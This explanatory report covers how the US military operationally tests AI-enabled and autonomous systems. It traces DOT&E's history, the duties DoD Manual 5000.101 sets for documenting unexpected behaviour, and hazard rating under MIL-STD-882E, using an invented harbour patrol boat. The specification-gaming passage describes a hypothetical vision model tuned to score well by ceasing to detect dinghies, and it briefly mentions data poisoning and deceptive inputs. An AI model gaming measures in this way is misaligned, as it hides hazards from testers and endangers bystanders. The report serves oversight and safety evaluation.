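# Tracking Unexpected Behaviour in Military AI and Autonomous Systems During Operational Testing

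## Operational testing and what AI changes about it

In operational test and evaluation, a military gives a complete system to ordinary troops, under conditions as close to combat as it can arrange, and judges whether the system is fit for its missions. Section 139 of Title 10, the part of U.S. federal law that governs the armed forces, defines it as a field test under realistic combat conditions to determine whether weapons, equipment or munitions are effective and suitable for use in combat "by typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. The typical user matters as much as the realistic conditions, because a radar that works when its designers run it may fail in a war, when a tired crew runs it.

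Since December 2024, Department of Defense guidance has also required testers to document unexpected behaviour in systems that use AI or act on their own. The difficulties with this requirement come largely from assumptions built into operational testing before AI arrived.

Developmental test and evaluation comes before operational testing and serves the engineers. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), written by a committee advising the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes how the work is traditionally divided. Developmental testers test components, subsystems and the integration of hardware with software, and check the results against the technical specification and the contract. Operational testers measure whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the whole system. For aircraft, the two phases have traditionally not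 overlapped. A system that fails its operational test goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes may enter service.

### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

The people who run a weapons programme have reasons to want good test results. Senator William Roth made this point when he opened a hearing on 23 June 1983, in a statement reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019). He argued that the contractor wants to reach production as fast as possible, and that officers and civilians in the Pentagon want the same because their reputations are at stake. He did not think the haste was all bad, but he wanted an independent check alongside it.

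Congress created that check the same year by establishing the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). *Test and Evaluation* (1997), a report by Congress's own auditors at GAO, traces the decision to reports that the people who bought weapons had a conflict of interest because they also oversaw the operational tests, that the tests were inadequate, and that systems that performed poorly reached the troops. Senators Pryor, Kassebaum and Roth wrote the measure as an amendment to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 1984, and a Republican-controlled Senate passed it by 91 votes to 5, according to POGO's *Congressional watchdog confirms weapon testing benefits* (2015), an advocacy group's defence of the office. Pentagon leaders and the defence industry had objected vehemently, according to the Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?*, a commentary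 that also favours strong testing.

The Director has unusual protection for a Pentagon official. The President appoints the Director, who must be a civilian, with the Senate's consent, and must give both houses of Congress the reasons for any removal. Under the U.S. Code, the Director and staff are independent of every official responsible for acquisition, and the Director may report views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone else's approval. The Director may advise on developmental testing but may not be responsible for it.

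Objections to the office continued after 1983. Ten years later, a Defense Department advisory panel on acquisition law concluded that DOT&E promoted unnecessary oversight, demanded too much detail in reports and restricted the services' discretion. In 1995, Pryor defended the office on the Senate floor while a conference committee considered repealing the law that had created it (Congressional Record, 1995).

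GAO's auditors examined 13 weapon programmes to assess the effect of DOT&E's oversight. Service testers often told them that the office's extra tests were unnecessary or beyond their resources, but the auditors found that its involvement consistently reduced uncertainty before the decision to start full production. GAO was not neutral, since it had testified in 1994 against weakening the office, but some of its cases are persuasive. The Air Force wanted to postpone testing mass parachute drops from the C-17 transport aircraft until after the production decision. DOT&E insisted on an earlier airdrop test, and testers found that turbulence behind aircraft in close formation could make parachutes oscillate, partly deflate or collapse. The office still exists, though GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) records large staff cuts in 2025.

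### From plan to production

Operational testers judge a system on up to four counts. The definitions now in use come from the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024):

- Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions, including when an enemy interferes or other users crowd the radio spectrum.
- Operational suitability is the degree to which forces can put the system into field use and keep it there. It takes in reliability, maintenance, training, the human interface and safety.
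- Survivability is the degree to which the system and its users can come through an attack and resume the mission.
- Lethality is the degree to which a weapon can destroy, disrupt or degrade the critical functions of its target.

Effectiveness depends on how well a unit performs with the system, so a machine with no faults can still be ineffective if soldiers cannot operate it. Survivability and lethality apply only to some systems.

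The Javelin, a portable anti-tank missile that the US Army was buying in the 1990s, ran into many problems between plan and production, and GAO's auditors recorded most of them. A programme of this kind starts from a test and evaluation master plan, in which the programme manager and the test team agree on the tests' purpose, methods, staffing, cost and limitations. Today's version also links each purchasing decision to the test data it requires. Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code bars operational testing of a major programme until DOT&E has approved the plans in writing.

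An operational test agency then runs the test. Each military department has its own, which reports to the head of the service, outside the chain of command that buys the weapon. The contractor's employees may take part in a major weapon's initial operational test only in the roles they would have in combat. Under the current Department of Defense instruction, a test that has lost required data counts as incomplete unless DOT&E waives the requirement.

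The Javelin had its initial operational test in 1993. After such a test, the agency and DOT&E each analyse the data. The Army concluded that the missile was suitable for combat, but DOT&E disagreed and backed the Army's own test agency in requiring another operational test to confirm that the launch unit was reliable. The Army improved the launch unit before the second test, and the improvements worked. But DOT&E had also required soldiers to carry the missiles a representative distance before firing them, and missiles that had been carried failed to leave the tube when gunners pulled the trigger. This realistic condition exposed a fault that nobody had been specifically looking for. The fault was in an external restraining pin and its wiring, and the Army redesigned the assembly.

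DOT&E must then report to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, giving the Director's opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Until it does, a major programme may not move beyond low-rate initial production, which the U.S. Code defines as the minimum quantity needed to supply test articles, establish a production base and allow an orderly increase. When the Javelin approached its full-production decision in 1997, the Army had made more than 50 design changes since the initial test. The Army considered successful technical tests sufficient assurance and planned no operational test until 1998, over a year after full production began. At DOT&E's insistence, further operational testing took place before the decision.

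The law requires a report from DOT&E before full production, but the report need not be favourable. As GAO acknowledged, DOT&E can reduce the risk of inadequate testing but cannot ensure that only proven systems go forward.

### One design, tested once

Operational testing depends on the assumption that troops will receive the same system the testers examined, and the dispute over those 50 changes was about that assumption. The initial operational test must use production articles or close equivalents. In the traditional sequence that the National Academies committee described, testing and development end when a system reaches full operational capability. When the design is fixed and the requirements are written down, testers can measure performance once and continue to rely on the result.

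This was always a simplification, because weapons get upgrades and the department has long had a category of follow-on tests for them. But a missile upgrade is designed by an engineer, recorded in a drawing and made on a known date, so somebody can decide whether it warrants a new test.

Testers also tacitly assume that results from the conditions they try will help them predict how a system behaves in conditions they do not. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally et al., 2020), a framework from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the US government, reduces test planning to four steps. Testers identify the system's tasks, choose measurable outcomes, list the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and pick test points that allow inferences across those conditions. These inferences make testing affordable. A crew that has fired a missile at one kilometre and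 at two can usually predict something about how it will perform at one and a half, because they know roughly how range affects a missile.

This reasoning is harder to apply to learned systems in several respects. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), the Department of Defense's guidance on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, contrasts conventional systems, whose decision logic programmers write by hand, with AI-enabled systems, which derive theirs from patterns in training data. A tester may find no line of code that shows why the system classifies one shape as a fishing boat and another as a raft. The National Academies committee considered it certain that models in service will meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. Its example was a model that mislabels an object because its training data contained no examples of that object. Such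 a mistake is trivial in itself but becomes serious if a targeting decision depends on it.

Testers vary the conditions they expect to matter, such as light, weather and range. But according to the Department of Defense manual, AI models commonly depend heavily on operating conditions in ways that are difficult to anticipate. An image classifier may depend on glare or the colour of a hull, and a test plan written without hull colour in mind will reveal this only by luck. Porter and colleagues write that black-box systems prevent testers from making inferences about scenarios they have not tested. They recommend giving testers access to the decision-making software. One obstacle is proprietary claims, which they report had already made several otherwise transparent systems opaque to testers.

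Results can also vary from run to run. The manual describes AI models as "stochastic", meaning that chance affects what they do. It can affect training, since the same data may produce different models, and it can affect the system in use. Even a model that always gives the same answer to the same image will never receive exactly the same image twice on open water. Variation is not new to testing, and DOT&E required enough repetitions to establish reliability long before neural networks became a concern. But with a learned system, it is harder to tell a chance failure from a condition that will cause the same failure every time.

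Retraining is the strongest reason not to rely on a single test. Developers of learned systems train, evaluate and retrain as conditions change, and each round can produce what is in effect a new design. The Army redesigned the Javelin's pin and wiring without changing the warhead, but retraining a vision model to recognise a new kind of craft may alter the parameters it used to recognise the old ones. Testers therefore have to test the retrained model under the old conditions as well as the new ones.

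Experts disagree about how much of the traditional procedure survives this. The National Academies committee concluded that the existing processes, with their clear line between developmental and operational testing, were not designed for AI and "consequently fail". Porter and colleagues hold that AI leaves the basic steps of testing intact but changes how well the standard techniques perform at each step. These positions are closer than they sound, because the committee objected mainly to a sequence with an end date, while Porter and colleagues defended the logic of drawing inferences from trials. The department has so far kept its framework and added to it. Its 2024 instruction calls for "more dynamic" follow-on testing of systems that evolve, and leaves programme managers to work out with the testers what should trigger it.

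### AI and autonomy are different things

The Department of Defense manual defines an AI-enabled system as one that operates wholly or partly by means of AI, and an autonomous system as one that has the authority to make decisions without human intervention. A system can use AI without being autonomous, and autonomy does not require machine learning.

A target-recognition aid that draws a box around a possible tank and leaves the gunner to decide is AI-enabled but has no authority to act. Its errors cause harm only when a gunner accepts them, so a test without gunners would miss most of what matters. A supply vehicle that drives a set route and stops for obstacles with no operator is autonomous, even if it only follows rules an engineer wrote. Engineers can read every rule, which makes the vehicle's behaviour easier to predict, but no driver can step in when the rules fit the situation badly.

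The boundary is less clear in practice. The manual defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans set, which is broad enough that the supply vehicle might count as AI too. Vague terms have already caused problems. Porter and colleagues recount that the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then a Pentagon AI office, asked acquisition programmes to report whether they involved AI. None replied, although the centre itself counted several hundred programmes involving AI. Budgets or politics may have contributed to the silence, as the paper acknowledges, but testers can hardly prepare for systems that nobody has identified. Porter and colleagues propose treating AI and autonomy together, as anything that makes decisions from information about its surroundings within a specific task, and then asking which decisions it makes: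 setting goals, defining the current situation, or choosing the next action.

This report uses an invented example from here on, in which a navy wants to buy a small uncrewed patrol boat. The boat must patrol a harbour, approach unknown craft and keep a safe distance of 50 metres from them. A learned vision component finds and classifies craft in the camera images, and hand-written rules then steer the boat. A supervisor ashore watches the video feed and can stop the boat or take over the controls. The boat is thus AI-enabled in defining the situation and autonomous in choosing its next action, while people set its goals. The navy's operational test agency has planned 60 test missions in real harbour traffic, with ordinary sailors as supervisors.

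## What US defence guidance requires

If the invented patrol boat belonged to the US Navy, its testers would work under DoD Manual 5000.101, which took effect on 9 December 2024. The manual requires them to document unexpected behaviour, evaluate safety and find out whether sailors notice when the boat behaves oddly. If the boat carried a weapon, the older DoD Directive 3000.09 would also apply. Official lists from the summer of 2026 still included both documents, but by then the President had ordered a new version of the directive, and DOT&E had promised in its March 2026 annual report to overhaul its testing manuals.

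### The directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive (DoDD) 3000.09 deals with weapons that might attack unintended targets. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required senior officials, including the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to review certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which replaced that version, lists among its purposes minimising the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements".

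Much of the 2012 text survived the revision. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns against autonomous weapons, compared the two versions and found that both define an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The new text drops the word "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference. The department also kept its list of possible causes of failure, which includes human error, malfunctions and degraded communications. The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* attributes the revision to changes in the department and the world, and to an internal requirement to reissue directives at set intervals.

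DOT&E cites the directive as one of two sources of authority for the manual, and test plans must satisfy the directive wherever it applies. The directive is meant to reduce failures that could cause one kind of harm, unintended engagements, while the manual covers behaviour whether or not it causes harm, including in unarmed systems. Suppose the invented boat, unarmed, circles a mooring buoy for ten minutes because its vision component has classified the buoy as a raft. The directive would not apply, but someone should still record the behaviour under the manual.

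### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 the President signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense, 90 days to update the directive, and it requires a review every year after that. The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, still showed the January 2023 text on 13 August, and no public report of a replacement has come to light since. Unless the department has issued a new version without publicity, testers must still satisfy the 2023 text.

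A yearly review would be much more frequent than before, since the 2012 directive stood for more than ten years. For testers, the definitions matter most, because they determine whether an armed system counts as autonomous and so which of the directive's requirements a test plan has to meet. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions over replacing them. It also notes that they have spread into public arguments outside the Pentagon, such as a dispute in February between the department and part of the AI industry.

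In a letter about the directive that June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that foreign adversaries would manipulate autonomous weapons to cause friendly fire or civilian harm. He also asked what safeguards protected civilians in countries that host US forces. Testing is one possible safeguard. The manual already addresses part of the first question by requiring testers who assess survivability and lethality to include techniques that an enemy might use against the AI itself, such as corrupting its data or feeding it deceptive inputs.

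The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* listed the manual on 11 July 2026 with no recorded change since December 2024. Four days later the department issued *DoWI 3600.03* (2026), an instruction on testing certain cyberspace capabilities. That instruction still relies on the manual's parent instruction, DoDI 5000.98, and on two of its sister manuals. The overhaul that DOT&E promised in March had therefore not reached these documents by mid-July.

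GAO auditors have also recommended that the department revise its test policies to bring testers into acquisition strategies, make testing iterative and keep end users involved throughout. They want testers to use digital twins as well, which are computer models that mirror a real system. None of these measures specifically concerns unexpected behaviour, but repeated testing would give testers more chances to see it. The department agreed with seven of GAO's thirteen recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

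### Who has to do what

DOT&E's briefing for the launch of the manual listed "Tracking of system safety and unexpected behavior". The phrase does not appear in the manual, which covers this work in several clauses that bind different people. The table lists the main ones, with paragraph numbers from the Department of Defense text. "Test organisations" here means the operational test agencies and the organisations that run live fire tests, which assess survivability and lethality.

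| Paragraph | Who must act | What the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2.b(3)(f) | Nobody named | Characterise emergent behaviour and negative test results as the system learns and changes |
| 3.3.a(2) | Operational test agency | Collect data to support an evaluation of system safety |
| 3.3.a(3)(f) | Operational test agency | Collect data on users' ability to recognise and react to unexpected behaviour |
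| 3.7.b(6) | The programme's test team | Document unexpected or emergent behaviour of the system under test |
| 4.1.a(10) | Authors of the test master plan | Include a strategy for evaluating safety in "AI critical functions" |
| 4.1.a(11) | Authors of the test master plan | Include a plan for monitoring changes that may require more testing |
| 4.3.b(2) | Test organisations | Document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment |
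| 4.3.b(5) | Test organisations | Support monitoring and governance of the fielded system |
| 4.3.b(6) | Test organisations | Enable timely detection of data drift |

The word "must" governs all nine duties. Elsewhere the manual uses "may" and "will", and it defines none of the three. "May" leaves a choice, but "will" is ambiguous because it can express an order or a forecast. For example, the manual states that test organisations "will" work with the programme manager on contract terms that give them access to the developer's models. A programme manager could read that as a description of usual practice. Two of the nine duties use "will" within a requirement introduced by "must". The agency must collect data to judge whether the system is effective and suitable, and that judgement "will also be informed by" an evaluation of safety and of users' reactions.

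The manual requires tests of the AI model on its own, but lists what they could cover under "may include". One item on that optional list is tracking the model's safety and instability under operationally relevant conditions, the manual's closest match to the briefing's phrase. Tests of the model within the complete system must include everything on their list. The navy in the invented example could therefore choose whether to run recorded harbour images through the vision component on a laptop, but it would have to examine how the component, the steering rules and the supervisor behave together.

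#### Before the test

Testers can recognise behaviour as unexpected only if somebody has stated what to expect. The manual does not require a list of predictions, but several of its planning clauses would produce some. The master plan must include a model card, a short document that records a model's capabilities, limitations and past performance. For the patrol boat, the card might state that the vision component finds 95 per cent of small craft by day and has never been given images of fog. Each statement is a prediction by the developer that a tester can check against the boat's behaviour.

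The programme manager, in coordination with the developer, must also give the test team the trained models, the relevant datasets and the rights to use them. This partly addresses Porter and colleagues' complaint about proprietary claims. Testers must withhold the independent test dataset from the developers. The dataset must include examples both like and unlike the training data, so that a model cannot do well merely by repeating what it has learned.

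One planning clause comes close to requiring a search for unexpected behaviour. Test plans must account for conditions that may push a system outside its "expected parameters and quantified bounds", such as data poisoning (the corruption of the data a model uses). To comply, someone has to write the bounds down. But the clause directs planners to account for these conditions by choosing test cases "within the specific performance envelope(s)", which seems to conflict with looking for behaviour outside the bounds. An envelope could be read generously to include known bad conditions, such as glare at sunset. On a strict reading, though, the boat's testers could comply without ever sending it into weather its developers had not considered.

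#### During the test

The clause that most directly requires a record of unexpected behaviour, 3.7.b(6), places the duty on the programme's test team, formally the "working-level integrated product team", and does not name the operational test agency. The manual adds only that the team must include experts in AI or autonomy, and refers to the parent instruction for the team's other responsibilities. This is a little surprising, because Congress wanted independent testers and the team also helps to shape the programme's requirements and contracts.

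The test organisations have a parallel duty under 4.3.b(2) to document unexpected *outcomes*, which can occur without unexpected behaviour, and vice versa. Suppose the invented boat swings sharply towards a ferry's wake, corrects itself and stays more than 50 metres from every craft. Its behaviour was unexpected, but the outcome was as intended. On another mission, the boat keeps its distance as predicted, but a fisherman takes fright and steers into a jetty. Together, the two clauses would capture both events if both groups kept thorough records. However, the manual does not require anyone to compare the records, and a test agency that looked only at outcomes would miss the swerve.

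For emergent behaviour, the guidance uses a stronger verb, "characterize", which implies working out when the behaviour appears and what form it takes. But the clause applies to a system that "learns and changes its behavior based on the input data it operates within", so a strict reader could conclude that it excludes the patrol boat, whose vision model stays frozen throughout the 60 missions. That exclusion would make little sense, because a frozen model can interact with hand-written rules in ways that nobody programmed. The same clause covers "negative test results", which may simply mean failures. It may instead mean the results of negative testing, which the glossary defines as deliberately giving software invalid or unexpected inputs.

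The guidance comes closest to requiring a count of unexpected behaviours in its clauses on users. The measures that inform the evaluation include how often a system performs "unintended tasks". The agency must also gather evidence on how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when the system leaves its expected performance envelope. In the example, testers would also have to learn whether the sailor ashore sees that the boat has begun to misjudge distances, and whether she acts in time to prevent a bad outcome.

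#### After the test

Three clauses extend the work into service, though in weaker terms. Test organisations must "support" monitoring of the fielded system and "enable" timely detection of data drift, a change over time in what the system's sensors take in. The manual's examples of support include automatic alerts and the ability to return to an earlier software version or a safer mode, but it does not specify who watches the alerts. The programme manager has a firmer obligation to set criteria in advance that will trigger new operational tests once troops have the system. For the boat, a rise in supervisor interventions could be one criterion, which would give the navy a concrete reason to test again. If the only criterion were a scheduled software release, the boat could keep patrolling without a new test while changes in harbour traffic made its performance worse.

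### What the manual leaves open

The manual's glossary defines nearly forty terms, but not "unexpected". It defines emergent behaviour as unexpected patterns, actions or behaviours that arise from the interactions of simple components within a complex AI system and that nobody explicitly programmed. This definition relies on the undefined term and makes all emergent behaviour unexpected, so "emergent" adds nothing to the phrase "unexpected or emergent behavior". The manual also uses related terms without defining them, including "unintended performance" and "problematic performance". Unintended performance can be fully expected, such as a false alarm rate that the developer has published.

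"System safety" is not defined in the glossary. It is explained only by an example in brackets, which mentions reducing AI accidents, mistakes or misuse that could harm "users, equipment, or other systems". The example omits bystanders, so an evaluator who read it literally could leave the fishermen in the hypothetical harbour out of the safety assessment, because they are not users of the boat.

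The Department of Defense manual also gives no instructions for reporting unexpected behaviour. It contains no reporting form, no list of facts to record, such as the time, the weather or the software version, and no severity scale to distinguish an untidy turn from a near collision. It does not provide a shared database where testers of one system could look up what testers of another had seen. It also sets no deadline for reporting and no rule on when to halt a test. For reports in general, it refers to DoDI 5000.98 and a manual on testing software, so any common format would have to come from those.

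This looseness has some merit. The same manual governs decision aids, supply vehicles and missile defence, and a fixed form written in 2024 might suit none of them well. A narrow definition of "unexpected" could also give a programme an excuse to leave out behaviour that nobody foresaw when the definition was written. Programmes can rank what they find to some extent, because each must carry out a mission-based risk assessment that sets the scope of testing and quantifies risks where possible. After a "significant" disturbance to the programme, test organisations can also reopen their reviews of whether a system is ready for testing.

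These arguments justify the open definition better than the missing record format. A minimum list of facts would not restrict what testers may notice, and results are hard to combine without one. The manual directs operational testers to make the most of all relevant data, including data from the contractor and developmental testing. If the contractor's engineers wrote "classifier anomaly, resolved" and the navy's testers wrote "boat turned towards swimmer, sun low, software version 4", nobody could tell whether the two entries described the same fault.

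The department has also produced a guidebook on the developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, the phase before operational testing. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* dates it to 27 February 2025, eleven weeks after the manual took effect. The guidebook is for testers who work with the engineers, so operational testers still need their own rules for recording what happens when sailors take over.

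Enforcement is also uneven. For systems on DOT&E's oversight list, only DOT&E can approve exceptions to the manual. The Under Secretary for acquisition enforces it for programmes on which that official makes the main purchasing decisions. The heads of the military departments and agencies enforce it for everything else, through their programme managers and test agencies. A small patrol boat might well fall into this last group, for which the manual does not specify who must approve exceptions.

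### The kinds of AI it does not cover

Paragraph 1.1.b excludes "reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn it a reward. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The department considers this the most mature area for operational testing and has committed to updating the manual as procedures for the other types mature. The boat's vision component is clearly within the manual's scope because it learned from labelled pictures of boats, rafts and buoys.

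The boundary is hard to apply. The preceding paragraph of the manual covers machine learning and "other forms of adaptive algorithms that enable autonomous decision-making", which describes reinforcement learning fairly well. The manual does not define "other advanced types". It also excludes generative models but lists one of their faults, hallucination, among the causes that may push a system out of bounds. The glossary defines hallucination as generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source.

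It is also unclear whether the exclusion applies to a component or a whole system. If the navy replaced the boat's hand-written steering rules with a policy trained by reinforcement learning but kept the vision component, the manual might still govern the vision component, the complete boat, or neither, since the paragraph excludes types of AI and contains no rule for systems that mix them. The text does not rule out even the least defensible reading, that adding a less predictable component frees the navy from documenting what the boat does. In July 2026, nineteen months after the manual took effect, the official list showed no amendment that might have settled the question.

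## What counts as unexpected, and when it is a safety matter

DoD Manual 5000.101 does not define "unexpected". In practice, behaviour is unexpected when it differs from what somebody predicted, so a useful record has to identify both the person and the prediction. Whether the behaviour is dangerous is a separate question, which the US military has a long-standing method for answering.

Suppose that on its twenty-third mission the invented patrol boat approaches a fishing vessel in good light. An inflatable support craft carrying a coxswain and two technicians follows about 200 metres behind. The patrol boat's vision component correctly identifies the fishing vessel. One of the hand-written rules then sends the boat to the nearest craft it has not yet identified. That is the support craft, because the developer's list of labels had no entry for this type of inflatable. The patrol boat turns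 round and heads for the support craft, which keeps coming because the coxswain has orders to stay close. At 90 metres the patrol boat cuts its engine, as its rules prescribe, but the gap keeps shrinking until the coxswain swerves. The two craft pass 25 metres apart, and no one is hurt.

The navy required the boat to keep 50 metres away from *unknown* craft. Nobody on the test would have called the support craft unknown, so on a strict reading no requirement covered the case.

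### Whose prediction

The developer wrote the rule about the nearest unidentified craft and, if asked, would have predicted the turn. The test director had written in that morning's plan that the boat would hold off the fishing vessel until the supervisor released it. The supervisor ashore expected the same, because nothing in her training suggested the boat might chase its own escort. The written specification contained no prediction. The turn was therefore unexpected for the test director and the supervisor but not for the developer.

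These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. If only the supervisor is surprised, the navy can change her training or her display. If the test director is surprised, the developer may have supplied poor documents. It is more worrying if the developer is surprised, because that may mean nobody understands that part of the design.

The specification is often the weakest source of predictions. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent or untestable. A tester who compared the boat's behaviour only with its requirements would have nothing to report about mission 23.

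The manual defines emergent behaviour as unexpected behaviour that arises from interactions and that nobody programmed. Emergent behaviour is therefore always unexpected, but some faults are unexpected without being emergent. If a corroded cable makes the rudder stick, the crew may not have expected it, but it is not emergent because only one part is involved. Oddly, the definition also means that the turn will no longer count as emergent once the test director adds it to his predictions for mission 24, even though the boat and its software have not changed.

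The definition also excludes behaviour that designers count on. A group of boats might spread evenly across a harbour because each one keeps away from its neighbours, though no line of code describes the overall pattern. Most engineers would call that pattern emergent, even though its designers would fully expect it. It seems better to drop "unexpected" from the definition, so that "emergent" describes where a behaviour comes from and "unexpected" describes whose prediction was wrong.

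### Neighbouring terms

Testers use several other words for behaviour they did not want or did not foresee, and each implies a comparison with something different.

A failure is a departure from a requirement, and people often expect failures. The boat's developer, for example, states a detection rate of 95 per cent, and so expects the boat to miss one small craft in twenty. Unintended behaviour is a departure from what the designers or commanders wanted, and it can also be expected. The Department of Defense manual defines a governable system partly as one that people can disengage when it shows unintended behaviour, but does not specify whose intentions count.

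Out-of-envelope behaviour occurs in conditions for which nobody has stated how the system should perform. If the boat's vision component performs badly in fog, it is operating outside its envelope, and the developer could have predicted the result because the training images included no fog.

Specification gaming means meeting the stated measure while defeating its purpose. The Department of Defense's *Unmanned System Safety Engineering Precepts Guide for DoD Acquisition* (2021) lists a closely related problem, "perverse instantiation", among the safety problems of autonomous systems, along with the possibility that a system causes unintended harm to complete its mission. Suppose the contract scored the invented boat on how rarely it recorded an approach within 50 metres of another craft, using the boat's own cameras to measure the distance. The developer's engineers could then tune the vision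 component until the score was excellent, but part of the improvement might come from dinghies that the component had stopped detecting, since the boat would not record approaches to them. A test director who had predicted only the score would see nothing unexpected, so a search for unexpected behaviour can miss this problem.

The table applies each term to the turn on mission 23.

| Term | What the behaviour is compared with | The invented boat's turn |
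|---|---|---|
| Failure | A written requirement | No, because no requirement covered the support craft |
| Unintended behaviour | What the navy wanted | Yes |
| Out-of-envelope behaviour | The stated range of conditions | Not for light or weather; arguable for types of craft |
| Specification gaming | The purpose behind a measure | No, because the turn improved no score |
| Emergent behaviour, in the manual's sense | What somebody explicitly programmed, and an unnamed person's expectations | Doubtful |
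| Unexpected behaviour | A stated prediction | Yes for the test director and supervisor, no for the developer |

The answer is "doubtful" partly because people could disagree about whether the turn was explicitly programmed. It followed from a rule that an engineer wrote, combined with a gap in a list of labels. The near collision looks more emergent because it also required the coxswain's orders, but the manual's definition concerns interactions "within a complex AI system", and the coxswain was in another vessel.

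### The problem of hindsight

After an accident, almost anything can look unexpected, though an engineer protecting his reputation may insist that he foresaw it. If testers decide afterwards what they had expected, the record will depend on who gives the account and what they stand to lose.

The best reply is to write predictions down before the test, each with a name and a software version. The test director's entry for mission 23 might read, "With two craft in view, the boat stays with the first until released." The turn contradicts that prediction, whatever anyone later claims to have known. The developer should write a separate list without seeing the tester's, so that comparing the two can expose disagreements before the boat leaves the quay. In this case, the comparison would have shown that the developer and tester disagreed about what the boat does after it identifies a craft.

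Written predictions can still be useless if they are too vague, such as "the boat will navigate safely", or so precise that they are constantly wrong, such as a heading given to the nearest degree. Each prediction therefore needs a tolerance. The list of predictions will also leave out most situations. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) argue in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, that the combinations of inputs, memory contents, missions and possible actions are too numerous to test even a representative sample. There are also too many to write a prediction for each. A general entry helps, such as "the boat will change course only for reasons on the list", because any other turn then contradicts a stated prediction.

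A more serious difficulty is that the predictions may be poor. Sparrow and colleagues point out that engineers have a theory of which problems are easy and which are hard for radar, but not for many autonomous systems. A wrong prediction may therefore reflect a gap in the tester's understanding more than a defect in the boat. That gap still matters, because commanders will rely on similar predictions when they send the boat out. But counting every departure from a prediction against the developer would be unfair, and would soon lead to very vague predictions.

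### Surprise and danger

People tend to treat surprising behaviour as dangerous and familiar behaviour as safe. The two properties vary independently, and all four combinations occur.

| | Safe in the circumstances | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected by the designers** | A ground radar gives false alarms on a windy day | A driver-assistance system ignores stationary obstacles |
| **Unexpected by the tester** | The invented boat takes a long way round, for a good reason | The invented boat turns towards its support craft |

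Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a Doppler radar, which detects fast-moving objects easily. With slow targets, wind can set off false alarms even when the radar is working correctly. Engineers can raise the detection threshold, but the radar then misses more real targets. Designers and trained operators both know about this nuisance, and the false alarms do little harm as long as somebody checks them before acting.

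The same paper discusses two incidents in which a Tesla on its semi-autonomous setting hit a stationary fire engine at 60 miles per hour. Radar on a moving car produces many false alarms for stationary objects. To avoid constant and possibly dangerous braking, the designers had the system ignore these signals and relied on the driver to watch for real obstacles. Sparrow and colleagues concluded that the system had "likely behaved as intended". They relied on press reports and wrote before the official investigations had finished, so their account of the cause is provisional. If it is right, the designers expected the car not to brake, but this presumably surprised the drivers.

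A surprising manoeuvre can be sound. Suppose the invented boat sets out to inspect a dinghy 300 metres away. The test director has predicted a straight run, but the boat goes round the far side of a moored barge. The video later shows a second dinghy, hidden from the shore, that the direct route would have passed within 50 metres. The detour was sound, and the test director learned something about the boat's rules. If he had called the detour a fault and the developer had removed the behaviour, the boat would have become less safe.

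The turn on mission 23 caused no harm, but it belongs in the unsafe column because a collision could easily have followed.

### How the US military rates a hazard

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, defines terms for describing how serious that was. A mishap is an event that unintentionally causes death, injury, illness, or damage to equipment, property, or the environment. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap. Engineers should eliminate hazards where they can and otherwise reduce the risk. These definitions apply whether or not anyone was surprised. Unlike the manual's example of system safety, they also cover bystanders, so harm to a fisherman in the water counts as much as harm to a technician.

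The standard, MIL-STD-882E, dates from May 2012, and no newer edition appears to have replaced it. GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), an entry in a commercial catalogue of standards, lists Change 1 of 27 September 2023 as the current text. In *MIL-STD-882E*, a briefing from the Pentagon's research and engineering office, DeLuca and Vega (2024) linked that change to the department's plan for reducing civilian harm. They also reported that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard and that a new edition, 882F, might follow if the department approved a revision. An Air Force (2026) safety supplement, dated 1 May, still referred to 882E.

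Risk under the standard combines severity with probability. Severity is catastrophic, critical, marginal or negligible, and any mishap that could kill counts as catastrophic. Probability is frequent, probable, occasional, remote or improbable, and the 2012 edition added a level for hazards that engineers have eliminated. A matrix rates each combination as a high, serious, medium or low risk. A catastrophic mishap rates as high if it is occasional, serious if remote and medium if improbable, so a possible death is never rated as a low risk.

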